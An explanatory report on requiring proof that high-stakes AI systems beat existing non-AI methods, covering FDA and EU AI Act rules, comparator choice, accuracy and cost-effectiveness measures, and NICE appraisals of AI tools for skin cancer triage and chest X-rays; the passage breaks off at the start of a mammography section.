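# Requiring evidence that AI beats existing non-AI methods before high-stakes deployment

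## What it means to ask whether AI is better than what it replaces

A comparison requirement is a rule that an AI system may be used only after evidence shows that it does better than its comparator, the method people would normally use without it. Proposals for such a rule concern high-stakes uses, where an error can harm someone's health or deprive them of liberty or income. Examples include software that reads scans, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending or drives a car. People already had a way of doing each of these jobs.

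Health systems already seek this kind of evidence through health technology assessment (HTA), a formal review of whether a health product does more good than current care and whether the gain is worth the cost. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this work and advises the National Health Service on what to pay for.

Assessors need to ask separately whether an AI system is safe, whether it performs as its maker claims, whether it is better than the alternative, and whether the gain is worth the cost. Arguments about AI often run these questions together, but a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. A program may find 90% of tumours, as its maker claims, in a hospital whose radiologists already find 92%. Another may slightly outperform the radiologists but cost as much as hiring two more. *Suitability of the Current Health Technology Assessment*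 (Farah, 2024) describes the HTA Core Model, a framework that a network of European assessment bodies designed for this work. Safety, clinical effectiveness and costs each have their own heading among the model's nine. The first heading covers the health problem and the technology already in use, so assessors describe current practice before they judge the new product.

The main reason to require a comparison is that a system can work as claimed and still leave people no better off, and nobody is likely to find out once it is in use. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) argues that investors in medical AI reward a licence far more than proof of benefit, and that insurers pay for licensed devices whether or not benefit has been shown, so makers have little reason to run a trial that might go against them. The main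 reason against the requirement is delay. People keep receiving the old method while evidence is gathered, and if the AI is better, some of them suffer for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical devices, raises a similar concern in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, saying that more oversight than a device needs can mean "unnecessary costs and delays" for patients and draws the agency's staff away from riskier products.

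### What a licence establishes

Licensing law deals mostly with safety and claimed performance. The FDA matches its scrutiny to the risk of the device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on any other product. A device of low or moderate risk can take an easier route, called 510(k), if a similar device, known as the "predicate", is already legally on sale. If there is no predicate, the maker can apply for De Novo classification. Of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of 2025, 1,376 took the 510(k) route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

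The test on that route is "substantial equivalence". FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), guidance the agency still refers to, reproduces the statutory definition. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it meets the definition. If the technology differs, the maker must supply data showing that the device is "as safe and effective as a legally marketed device", and the device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Congress has also told the agency to request only the minimum information that would support a finding of substantial equivalence.

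The FDA describes this standard as comparative, but the maker only has to show that its device matches another device, often an earlier program of the same type. A company selling scan-reading software does not have to show that radiologists do better with the software than without it. If nobody measured the benefit of the earliest program in a line, each successor can match the one before without anyone knowing whether any of them helps. Premarket approval requires more evidence, but not proof that the device is better than existing care.

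The American review is still more than a formality. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency looked back over several years of clearances under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every one of those submissions on hold at some point, in each case partly because of weak performance testing or results, and many came from makers who already held a clearance. The agency also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a program went wrong. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA therefore presses makers hard on whether a device performs as they claim, but not on whether patients would do better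 with something else.

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as "high-risk", including those for listed uses such as hiring, education and policing, and those inside products already covered by EU safety law. Out-Law's *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* summarises the duties for these systems as covering risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy. A company can meet all these duties without comparing its system with the method it replaces.

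The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, moving their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* calculates these delays as 16 and 12 months. The amendment kept the Act's core requirements, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The provisional deal gave medical devices no exemption comparable to the one for machinery, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, so they will probably have to satisfy both the Act and European device law.

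### Choosing the comparator

Anyone who writes a comparison requirement has to specify what the AI must beat. One option is current practice, which is whatever the hospital, court or office does today. This baseline is suitable for forecasting the effect of deployment, because current practice is what people will get if the AI isn't deployed. It can also be easy to beat, since many places lag behind the methods that work best.

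Comparing AI with current best practice, the best method already available for the task, is a harder test. It stops a maker from taking credit for gains that a cheaper improvement would have delivered. But it can also lead to the rejection of an AI that would help. A rural clinic that cannot recruit a specialist learns little from a study in which specialists beat the AI. Its patients may face a four-month wait or no examination at all, so the realistic comparator for them is doing nothing. Even doing nothing can be better than using the AI, because a screening test that finds many growths that would never have caused harm can leave people worse off than no test.

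The comparison should include a simple formula even where nobody uses one yet. A nurse, for example, can add up a points score on paper at almost no cost. If the score predicts as well as a model with hundreds of inputs, the model's buyer has paid for complexity that adds no accuracy. A study that compares the model only with unaided human judgement cannot show this, because the formula might have beaten the humans by the same amount.

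A human expert is the most obvious comparator but the hardest to define, because experts differ. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports two possible standards from the paper: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". A system could beat the median clinician and lose to the panel, so whether it is better than a human expert depends on which standard is used. In a passage that DHInsights quotes, the agency suggests testing whether a device equals or surpasses the reference clinicians. Such a test would bring American licensing closer to requiring a comparison than it has been, but FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative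 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

Many tools assist experts rather than replace them, so the relevant comparison is between clinicians with the tool and clinicians without it. Testing the tool against clinicians measures something else and can give the opposite result, for example when clinicians overrule the tool in exactly the cases where it is right.

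Disputes over which comparator to use have no general solution, but much of the damage comes from letting the AI's maker choose the comparator after seeing the data. A rule can prevent this by naming the comparator in advance. Where current practice and best practice differ widely, the rule can require comparisons with both.

### From stored data to outcomes

Evidence about an AI system comes in stages, each slower and more expensive than the one before. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes these stages in the FDA's discussion paper. Developers can begin with benchmarks and retrospective tests, in which the system works through records of real patients whose diagnosis is already on file. The next stage is shadow running, in which the system works beside the existing method on live cases but nobody acts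 on its output. Researchers can then conduct prospective studies, which follow patients from the moment staff begin to use the tool. The FDA does not propose that every device go through every stage.

Results from each stage of testing can overturn those from the stage before. Stored records often come from a few well-equipped hospitals and may not resemble the next hospital's patients. Shadow running exposes that problem, along with missing data and late test results, but staff don't see the output, so it can't show how they will respond. Once they do see it, they may ignore a correct alert or defer to a wrong one. Hendrix, Veenstra and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Economic Value of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* that a hospital may have to rearrange its work around such a tool, and that a badly introduced one can add to the clinicians' workload it was meant to reduce. Generative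 products, which reached the clinic after that paper was written, have made evaluation harder because an outside company can update the underlying model after the study ends.

Even a tool that staff use well may not improve patients' health. An earlier diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists, the patient receives it, and it works better when started sooner. Researchers therefore separately measure accuracy, process (such as time to diagnosis), and patient outcomes (such as death, disability and quality of life).

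Very little of the evidence about medical AI measures patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials and publications on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. They found trials for 34. The main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit in 28 of these, a process measure in three, and an outcome that patients would feel in three. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the team found registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages and could have missed trials that began after clearance, and because the FDA holds some safety data that it does not publish. But even if they missed nine outcome trials for each one they found, about 98% of the devices would still have none. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier count of 691 devices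 cleared up to 2023, similarly found only six whose summaries reported a randomised trial.

Whether a requirement should demand evidence of better outcomes, or only of better accuracy, depends on what other research has already established. If good trials have shown that finding a disease early saves lives, a study showing that the AI finds more of the same disease, with no more false alarms, provides most of the evidence needed. If no such link has been established, a gain in accuracy only justifies further study.

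### Measuring "better"

The sensitivity of a yes-or-no test is the share of true cases it finds, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 20 are ill. The existing method has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, so it finds 17 of the 20 and raises false alarms for 49 of the 980 healthy people. An AI system with 90% on both measures finds 18 and raises 98 false alarms. The clinic gains one more diagnosis, but 49 more healthy people are frightened and need a follow-up test. These figures alone don't determine which method is better, because someone also has to decide how many false alarms one extra diagnosis is worth.

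Most AI systems produce a score, and the user picks the cut-off above which the score counts as a yes. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. To describe a system without fixing a cut-off, researchers report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random true case above a random non-case:

AUROC = P(score of a random case > score of a random non-case)

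Ties count as half in the AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing two systems on the same data, but it averages over every possible cut-off, including many that no clinic would use. A system can therefore have the higher AUROC and still do worse at the cut-off a clinic uses. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the condition is, which largely determines how many alarms are false.

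A randomised trial is the strongest design for a comparison. Researchers randomly assign patients or clinics to the AI or the comparator, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck, and a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the method. Without randomisation, a hospital that adopts AI may also be richer and better staffed, and an analyst can easily attribute better results to the software when they came from the staff.

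A trial can test whether a new method is superior to its comparator or non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Researchers judge both using the confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data. Suppose the comparator finds 80% of cancers and the researchers set a margin of five percentage points. If the interval for the AI's detection rate minus the comparator's runs from +1 to +6 points, the AI is superior. If it runs from −3 to +4, the AI is non-inferior, because even the worst plausible difference is within the margin, but the trial hasn't shown that the AI is better. An interval from −8 to +5 establishes neither finding. A press release could truthfully describe that result as "no significant difference", which readers could easily mistake for proof that the two methods are equally good.

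Strictly, non-inferiority does not satisfy a rule that asks for something better. It can still be enough if the AI is cheaper or frees scarce staff, since the money or staff time saved can do good elsewhere. But if each new product may be up to five points worse than the last, four generations could lower detection from 80% to 60% even though every trial succeeded. Requiring each product to be compared with the best available method, rather than the most recent one, prevents this drift.

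### Putting a price on the gain

To weigh a gain in health against its cost, assessors need a common unit. Many use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. Ten years at 0.7 of full health count as seven QALYs. NICE prefers quality scores based on the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on which people rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A model built on the general public's judgements of different health states converts the answers into a single number. Assessors then count the incremental benefit, which is the benefit the new method adds beyond its comparator.

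The usual summary is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is extra cost divided by extra QALYs. A treatment that costs £50,000 more than current care and adds two QALYs has a ratio of £25,000 per QALY. The assessor compares this figure with a threshold, which represents what the health service would pay for a QALY if it spent the money on something else. In practice the threshold is also a political choice. The government raised the range that NICE applies from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, with effect from 1 April 2026, according to *NICE Committee Decisions and Reasoning Around Acceptable ICERs*. So far NICE has announced the higher range only for medicines and other products that go through its technology appraisals, not for its separate guidance on digital products.

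The ratio has an awkward property. A product that costs £24,000 more and adds one QALY has the same ratio as a product that saves £24,000 and loses one. Net health benefit avoids the confusion:

Net health benefit = extra QALYs − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

The last term converts the cost into the health that the same money would have produced elsewhere. A positive result means patients as a whole gain.

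An invented example shows how much the choice of comparator matters. A hospital group is considering an AI reader for its scans. Compared with current practice, the reader would add 5 QALYs over a year for an extra £120,000. That is £24,000 per QALY, just below the bottom of NICE's range and so acceptable value. But the group could instead spend £30,000 on a non-AI upgrade, such as better scheduling and a second look at doubtful scans, which would add 4 QALYs. The group can choose only one of the two.

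| Comparison | Extra QALYs | Extra cost | Cost per extra QALY | Net health benefit at £25,000 | Net health benefit at £35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reader against current practice | 5 | £120,000 | £24,000 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| Upgrade against current practice | 4 | £30,000 | £7,500 | +2.8 | +3.1 |
| AI reader against upgrade | 1 | £90,000 | £90,000 | −2.6 | −1.6 |

The AI passes when compared with current practice but fails when compared with the upgrade, because each extra QALY it provides over the upgrade costs £90,000, more than twice the top of the range. An assessor who doesn't know about the upgrade will approve the AI and believe, correctly, that it is better than what the hospitals do now.

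The reader's pass against current practice is also less secure than its failure against the upgrade. At the £25,000 threshold, it needs to deliver 4.8 QALYs to break even with current practice, so it would fail if the study had overstated its benefit by a twentieth. It would also have failed at the old lower limit of £20,000. To beat the upgrade at £25,000, it would have to deliver 7.6 QALYs instead of 5. Alternatively, the maker could cut the price. NICE values one extra QALY at between £25,000 and £35,000, so the reader becomes a better purchase than the upgrade once its cost over current practice falls below £55,000 at the lower threshold, or £65,000 at the higher one.

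The same subtraction works outside medicine, but the units are harder to agree on. A benefits office can count wrongful refusals and a school district can count dropouts, but neither has an accepted monetary value for avoiding one. An evaluation can therefore show that an AI system does better without showing whether the improvement justifies the cost.

Within medicine, few researchers had done the full calculation for AI by the start of this decade. *Systematic Review of Health Economic Evaluations Focused on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Voets, Veltman and colleagues, 2022) screened 884 studies and found 20 that qualified as economic evaluations. Eight of these looked mainly at whether the AI saved money, and only three measured the gain in QALYs. Interest has grown since then. Farah's search found 484 articles on technology assessment and AI devices from between 1990 and 2023,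 more than half of them from 2020 or later. But a QALY estimate needs data on how long and how well patients live, and such data are still scarce. Abulibdeh and colleagues found only three trials with that kind of outcome as their main measure.

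## How NICE appraises AI tools for the health service in England

A company licensed to sell a medical AI product in Britain can offer it to any hospital. NICE appraises such products for the National Health Service (NHS) through its HealthTech programme, which covers diagnostic tests, medical devices and digital products but not medicines. Few AI products come with data on patient outcomes, so how the programme treats products without such data affects most of the AI products it appraises.

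### From scope to recommendation

NICE's staff begin an appraisal by writing a scope, which sets out what the product is for, which patients it would serve, which outcomes NICE will consider and what the product will be compared with (the comparator). The scope typically takes about ten weeks to prepare, according to NICE's *Processes for developing guidance in the HealthTech programme*, and NICE settles it before the evidence review begins. Under NICE's manual for the programme, the comparator is established practice in the NHS or care that existing guidance recommends. If hospitals currently do nothing, the comparator is "no activity". Staff normally leave the product out of the comparator, even if some hospitals have started to use it. They must also choose outcomes that matter to the decision, whether or not anyone has measured them.

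An external assessment group, such as PenTAG at the University of Exeter, then reviews the evidence. This takes 12 to 30 weeks. Companies answer the group's questions, can send in unpublished studies, and may check its report for factual errors.

The group usually also builds an economic model to estimate the product's extra cost and extra QALYs over its comparator. Trials rarely follow patients from a diagnostic test through treatment to recovery or death, so NICE lets the group link separate studies, for example on the software's accuracy, what doctors do with a positive result, and how much early treatment helps. An error in any link makes the estimate wrong. The group can also calculate a "switching value", such as the sensitivity below which the product would no longer be worth its price.

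NICE can accept a product that gives patients slightly less benefit than current care if it saves enough money. If the product looks at least as good as current care, NICE may compare costs alone. This approach is closer to the net health benefit calculation than to a strict comparison requirement.

A standing NICE committee considers the group's report and drafts a recommendation. Clinicians, patients and other experts can advise the committee but leave before it decides. Companies and other interested parties have 15 working days to comment on the draft. When the final version is ready, they have 21 days to point out factual errors or complain that NICE broke its own procedure. A disagreement about how to interpret the science doesn't count as a factual error. Complaints that pass an initial check go to a resolution panel of two NICE board members.

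### Routes and verdicts

NICE chooses one of three routes for each appraisal, mainly according to how much evidence exists and how widely the NHS already uses the products.

| Route | Products it suits | What the committee decides |
|---|---|---|
| Early use | Little NHS use, limited evidence, a serious unmet need | Whether the product has "plausible potential" to meet the need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks |
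| Routine use | More evidence, including products that return after a period of early use | Whether the evidence shows benefit and value for money against the comparator |
| Existing use | Groups of similar products already established in the NHS | Whether any product is worth more than the others |

The routine-use route is the only one where NICE asks for the kind of proof needed to meet a comparison requirement. On the early-use route, a product needs only a believable case. On the existing-use route, there may be no outside comparator, because the products themselves have become standard care and the committee compares them with one another. If hospitals widely adopt a type of AI before anyone evaluates it, NICE may therefore end up asking which version to buy without having established that any of them beats the older method.

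The most favourable verdict, "can be used", means routine use paid for from core NHS funds and is available only on the routine-use route. A committee can instead make a conditional recommendation, "can be used during the evidence generation period", which allows use for a limited time while specified missing evidence is collected. If the verdict is "more research is needed", the product gets no core NHS funding, but hospitals can still use it with money from the company, a research grant or another source. The remaining verdict is "should not be used". On the existing-use route, the committee either prefers a product over its rivals or lists what buyers should consider.

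A conditional recommendation normally lasts three years. The company has to organise and fund the studies. NICE contacts the company after six months to check that work has begun, asks about progress after a year, and expects a report every year after that. NICE can withdraw the recommendation if the company stops cooperating or if the studies won't answer the essential questions.

These verdicts do not have the force of a licence. MTRC's *Med Tech-related technology assessments from NICE in May 2026* (2026), a summary by a reimbursement consultancy, describes them as not binding but typically followed. NICE expects clinicians to take its guidance "fully into account" while using their own judgement about each patient. An NHS organisation can decline to buy a product that NICE has recommended.

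That is changing for a few products. Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026) describes a scheme under which the NHS will pay for selected high-impact technologies everywhere, as it does for medicines. The first topics are a capsule sponge test for oesophageal cancer and AI tools for identifying prostate and breast cancer. According to NICE's annual report, the scheme has a funding mandate, so approval commits the NHS to paying. In March 2026, a paper for NICE's board proposed choosing future topics by their likely cost, their evidence and how much they would transform services. A wrong approval has worse consequences under this scheme than under ordinary guidance, because local buyers can't act as a second check.

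### AI triage of suspected skin cancer

The appraisal of DERM, a program made by Skin Analytics, shows how much the early-use test can matter. General practitioners in the UK send dermatologists 1.2 million referrals a year, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. Specialists therefore handle about 680,000 urgent referrals a year for people without skin cancer, while patients with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait.

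DERM is meant to remove harmless cases from the urgent pathway. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and the program assigns the lesion to a category, choosing the most serious if several fit. If the category is benign, the patient leaves the pathway with advice on what to watch for. Otherwise a dermatologist looks at the case remotely. The company charges £30 per referral, and a review by NHS staff adds £8.20.

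NICE's two comparators were teledermatology, in which a dermatologist assesses photographs without AI, and a face-to-face appointment. For each comparator, the committee had one study with a direct comparison.

| Comparator | DERM's sensitivity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | DERM's specificity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teledermatology (DERM-005 study) | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
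| Face-to-face (DERM-003 study) | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

DERM performed about as well as dermatologists working from photographs. Compared with dermatologists who saw the patient, it found a similar share of cancers but correctly cleared only 45 of every 100 harmless lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 77.

Neither study tested whether the methods were equivalent. The committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and concluded that it had no evidence DERM was less sensitive. This does not show non-inferiority. The percentages and intervals for the teledermatology study fit a sample of 67 cancers, of which DERM caught 63 and the dermatologists 65. A sample that small can't rule out a difference that would matter across the NHS.

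The company also supplied records from NHS services that used DERM between 2020 and 2023. The records covered 85,955 lesions, and DERM's reported sensitivity was 97%. But only 27,747 of these lesions had been assessed in hospital services by a recent version and had a final outcome recorded. NICE gives no corresponding sensitivity figure for dermatologists.

The economic case was weaker than the accuracy data. The outside group described how an economic model should work but didn't produce results from one, so the committee relied on the company's early modelling. This suggested that DERM could be good value compared with face-to-face appointments. It was unclear whether DERM was good value compared with a well-established teledermatology service, because nobody knew what share of harmless lesions such a service clears. Estimates of this share, the service's specificity, ranged from 35% to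 84.3%. The company assumed a specificity of 42% for DERM, based on actual use, which was well below the 73% in the teledermatology study.

If 1,000 urgent referrals included 60 cancers and 940 harmless lesions, DERM would clear 395 (42%) of the harmless ones. Dermatologists working from photographs would clear 329 at the lowest estimate and 792 at the highest. DERM could spare the service 66 further assessments or create 397 extra ones, depending on which estimate is right.

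Having a health professional check DERM's results reduces the risk of missed cancers but also reduces the saving. The outside group estimated that this check would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, but at two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the cases that DERM had marked for discharge. About a quarter of lesions weren't suitable for DERM, for example because of hair or because they were on the palms or under nails. Clinical experts also doubted that moving patients from the urgent queue to the routine one would free any specialists' time overall. There was little data on people with black or brown skin. One of the two comparison studies had no participants with black skin, and in the other they made up 1%.

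The committee did not recommend DERM for use in the NHS. Stakeholders complained that the committee had not followed NICE's procedure, and the resolution panel agreed. The committee had accepted that DERM wouldn't miss more cancers than dermatologists, that it might halve referrals to dermatologists within the urgent pathway, and that the NHS could manage the risks. The panel decided that the committee had misapplied the early-use test, because under the early-use rules those findings led to a conditional recommendation. NICE changed the guidance accordingly, without any new evidence about DERM.

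The recommendation, now numbered HTG746, still stands. NICE allows core NHS funding for DERM for three years from publication, until May 2028. A health professional must review results for people with black or brown skin, and services must monitor the program's accuracy. The company must collect the missing evidence, including how DERM compares with teledermatology alone in its accuracy and its effect on appointments and biopsies. NICE therefore requires the comparison, but allows DERM to be used with patients while the evidence is collected. In March 2026, NICE updated its description of the evidence needed but didn't change the recommendation.

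### Chest X-rays and heart scans

NICE appraised software that reads chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer by the same route and reached a stricter verdict. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) covered X-rays ordered by general practitioners. The makers hoped the software would help staff find more cancers and move suspicious images to the front of the queue. NICE defined the comparator as a radiologist or specially trained radiographer reading the image without AI.

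The committee could not tell how well the software identified the relevant abnormalities, or whether putting some X-rays first shortened the time to diagnosis and treatment, according to NICE's summary for the public. NICE updated the guidance in February 2025 and has also renumbered it HTG696, but still concludes that more research is needed. It applies this conclusion to 13 named products, including ones from Siemens Healthineers, Samsung and Lunit, and allows access to them only through company, research or non-core NHS funding.

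Hospitals could get that kind of funding from the £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund, which the government announced in June 2023, three months before the guidance came out. Chest X-rays were among its priorities. NICE presents the fund as a source of evidence because officials would help the winning hospitals evaluate the software in use. It may prove to be one, but the value of that evidence depends on whether the evaluations include X-rays read without AI. The fund also meant that NICE's research-only verdict did not keep the software away from patients, and mainly determined which budget could pay for it.

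EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Tools Show Wide Accuracy Gap in UK Study* has since reported that accuracy varied widely among seven commercial products tested on more than 5,000 chest X-rays from primary care patients. This supports NICE's usual practice of not accepting one company's study as evidence for another company's product. But comparing the products with each other can't show whether a radiologist does better with one of them than without, so the finding doesn't settle the question in the guidance.

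Two early-use decisions from May 2026 suggest that NICE's committees give considerable weight to a product's risk. MTRC reports that NICE limited four AI tools for analysing heart ultrasound scans to research use. Two of them might save time and be good value, but the committee couldn't tell whether any would shorten waiting lists or be safe enough for the NHS. NICE conditionally recommended seven digital products that help people manage their asthma, although the evidence for those was also thin, consisting mostly of small observational studies with no clear long-term results. A likely reason for the different verdicts is that a misread heart scan can do more harm than a poor asthma app.

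### Gate or managed entry

In *NICE evaluations of AI and digital technologies*, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues at NICE found 236 technologies in 33 evaluations between 2010 and 2026. Of these evaluations, 28 (85%) took the early-use route and six were still in progress. Among the 27 published topics, 23 (85%) recommended conditional or routine access to at least some of the products. In 15 (56%), NICE listed some missing data on effectiveness as essential, either because nobody had compared the product with standard care or because studies hadn't followed patients for long enough.

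The last two figures must overlap, so at least 11 of the 27 topics both gave at least one product access and had an essential gap in the effectiveness data, though in some topics the gap may have concerned a different product. This is what one would expect of a system designed to let promising products into the health service and study them there, but it would be a failure under a rule that required proof of benefit before use.

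However, the 85% approval figure makes AI's record look better than it is. A topic counts as a success even if only one product out of ten is approved, and many of the 236 technologies are apps or websites without AI. Leonard, Warttig and Gildea, in *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence*, looked only at guidance that involved AI. They presented their results in November 2025, when about a third of the 16 documents they found were still in development. Ten of the 16 restricted the AI to research because the evidence was insufficient. NICE has evidently been stricter with AI than with digital products in general, although the two counts are based on different classifications of guidance and can't be compared exactly.

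NICE therefore blocks core NHS funding for the AI products that it restricts to research. For those it recommends conditionally, it operates a form of managed entry, in which the NHS pays for a product on condition that its maker later supplies better evidence. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE's early value assessment*, apply that term to the early-use route, formerly called early value assessment. They work at PenTAG, so they carry out the process they describe. They support the idea but worry about how NICE enforces the conditions.

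Lovell and colleagues mainly object that NICE sets no quality standards for the data that companies collect. A company that does nothing may lose its recommendation, but one that runs a poor study faces no clear penalty beyond a greater risk of rejection after three years of NHS sales. Most of the planned evidence comes from routine records, not randomised trials, and the NHS often lacks suitable datasets. Public funding for the studies has been limited to one round, which supported seven projects. Lovell and colleagues also point out that drug companies with similar agreements often failed to collect the data they had promised.

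The early-use route also changes who bears the risk. Lovell and colleagues see risks and benefits in both waiting and paying early, and regard the choice as a judgement for the committee. If the NHS waits for proof, the company carries the financial risk, but patients lose out if the product turns out to be good. If the NHS pays first, other patients lose the care that the money would have bought, for nothing if the product turns out to be poor. Hospitals can't recover what they spend on training staff and connecting software to their records, and removing a product may add to the cost. The NHS can waste as much on a cheap, low-risk product used by a million people as on an expensive one used by a few thousand.

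The speed of the early-use route makes errors more likely. The outside group has nine weeks, and a single appraisal can cover as many as 14 products. NICE doesn't require the group to formally assess each study's risk of bias. PenTAG reviewed seven digital therapies for depression and could estimate value for money for only three. Lovell and colleagues think that a quick review can separate clearly promising products from clearly poor ones but can't judge borderline cases. They add that a company has a strong incentive to charge the most the NHS would pay, which makes any carefully priced product a borderline case.

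It is too soon to know whether the conditions work. By May 2025, NICE had published 21 of these early appraisals, and none had completed its evidence collection. Lovell and colleagues expected the first reassessments in 2026. The system will work only if NICE withdraws products that don't provide the expected benefits, because a conditional recommendation that always becomes permanent amounts to approval on weaker evidence.

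Demanding a randomised trial for everything would not necessarily be better. Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir, NICE's principal scientific adviser for AI, has called it a "false dichotomy" that companies must have trial data to win a recommendation. According to Medtech Insight's *Companies Must Establish A 'Realistic Value Proposition' For AI Products, NICE Says*, she said people want robust evidence "comparing AI to ground truth", meaning the correct answer for each case.

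She is right that a trial isn't always needed to compare accuracy. Researchers can have the AI and the clinicians assess the same patients and check both against biopsy results, which removes most of the differences that randomisation is meant to balance. But checking the AI alone against ground truth doesn't show that it is better than existing methods. Accuracy studies also can't show whether patients would be diagnosed sooner and staff would have more time, the question that held up both the skin and chest X-ray products. To find out, researchers need to observe services with and without the software, and the most convincing way would often be to choose at random which clinics receive it first.

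### Products that change after the appraisal

Even good evidence may soon go out of date. NICE asked its Decision Support Unit, a research group at the University of Sheffield, how its methods should adapt to newer kinds of AI. Hill, Pulsford and colleagues responded in February 2026 with *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*, based on a review of 37 documents. The report gives their own views, which NICE doesn't have to adopt.

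They use "frontier AI" to mean systems that keep changing after installation and whose effects depend heavily on how a hospital sets them up. Their example is an assistant built into electronic patient records that drafts notes, summarises a patient's history and prepares follow-up tasks. The term doesn't cover a program that only flags a suspected collapsed lung on an X-ray and that its maker rarely updates. DERM is closer to this simpler kind because its algorithm doesn't update itself.

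It is hard to say exactly what NICE has appraised when an AI assistant is easy to change. The supplier can replace the underlying language model or alter its instructions and safety controls. A hospital can connect the assistant to different documents or let it take actions that once needed a doctor's approval. Any of these changes can affect safety and cost, even if the version number stays the same. This leads to evidence decay, in which a study becomes less relevant as the product, its users or the alternatives change. Evidence about a drug also becomes less relevant as better treatments arrive, but the drug itself does not change.

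NICE would need to decide which changes are big enough to require a new review. Hill and colleagues warn that a strict threshold would tempt suppliers to make changes quietly, while a loose one would let important changes through. They also note that NICE used to promise reviews of its medicines guidance after a set period but seldom carried them out. Staff often had to do considerable work just to find out whether important new evidence existed.

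Comparators are another weak point. Hill and colleagues found that evaluations often use old records that don't reflect how clinicians make decisions, or compare the AI with another algorithm instead of standard care. Many of the evaluations come from health systems unlike the NHS.

Informal use of AI makes the baseline harder to define. Canada's Drug Agency, which Hill and colleagues cite, has observed that some clinicians already use general-purpose AI without their employer's approval or any training. "Usual care" may therefore include doctors consulting a chatbot at some hospitals but not others. NICE's manual normally leaves the product under review out of the comparator, which keeps the question clear but may overstate what a hospital would gain if its staff already use something similar. Hill and colleagues suggest that guidance should also set minimum conditions for use, such as approved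 tasks, training and local audits, because the practical choice may be between supervised and unsupervised use.

The most important of the 12 recommendations would tie NICE's guidance to a particular version, set-up and purpose, and list the changes that trigger a review. These might include a new group of patients, more autonomy for the software or a major new connection to patient records. Signs of harm in actual use would also trigger a review. Suppliers would have to submit an advance plan for testing and announcing updates, as the FDA already asks of some device makers. NICE would appraise the clinician and the software together, and would make each appraisal team justify its comparator at the scoping stage. Conditional recommendations would come with explicit criteria for stopping.

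Hill and colleagues think NICE could make the easier changes soon. It could require better justification of comparators and clearer disclosure from companies, assess the clinician and software together, and model costs over a product's whole life. They think tying guidance to software versions and expanding conditional recommendations would need pilots and agreed definitions. The hardest changes, in their view, include requiring a full technical specification of each system, requiring plans for future changes, and building up NICE's own expertise.

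One of the central remedies, tying guidance to a specific version of a system, is ranked as moderately feasible. But it depends partly on requiring suppliers to specify their systems, which is ranked in the least feasible group. Until suppliers have to provide specifications, NICE could tie its guidance only to whatever description a company chooses to give.

NICE's manual already contains a simpler safeguard. When a product is likely to change often, the guidance can state the level of performance the product must maintain to remain good value. This avoids arguments about what counts as a new version, as long as someone keeps measuring performance. But it doesn't account for changes in the comparator. If teledermatology services learned to clear many more harmless lesions, DERM could still meet its accuracy target but no longer be worth £30 a referral.

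## Computer-aided mammography, adopted before the evidence and tested again later

Software for breast screening has a much longer record than the products NICE has conditionally recommended. American clinics began using it to help read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) in the late 1990s, and by 2015 researchers had strong evidence that it wasn't helping. A Swedish team has since tested a modern successor in a large randomised trial, with much better results.

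### Approval and payment

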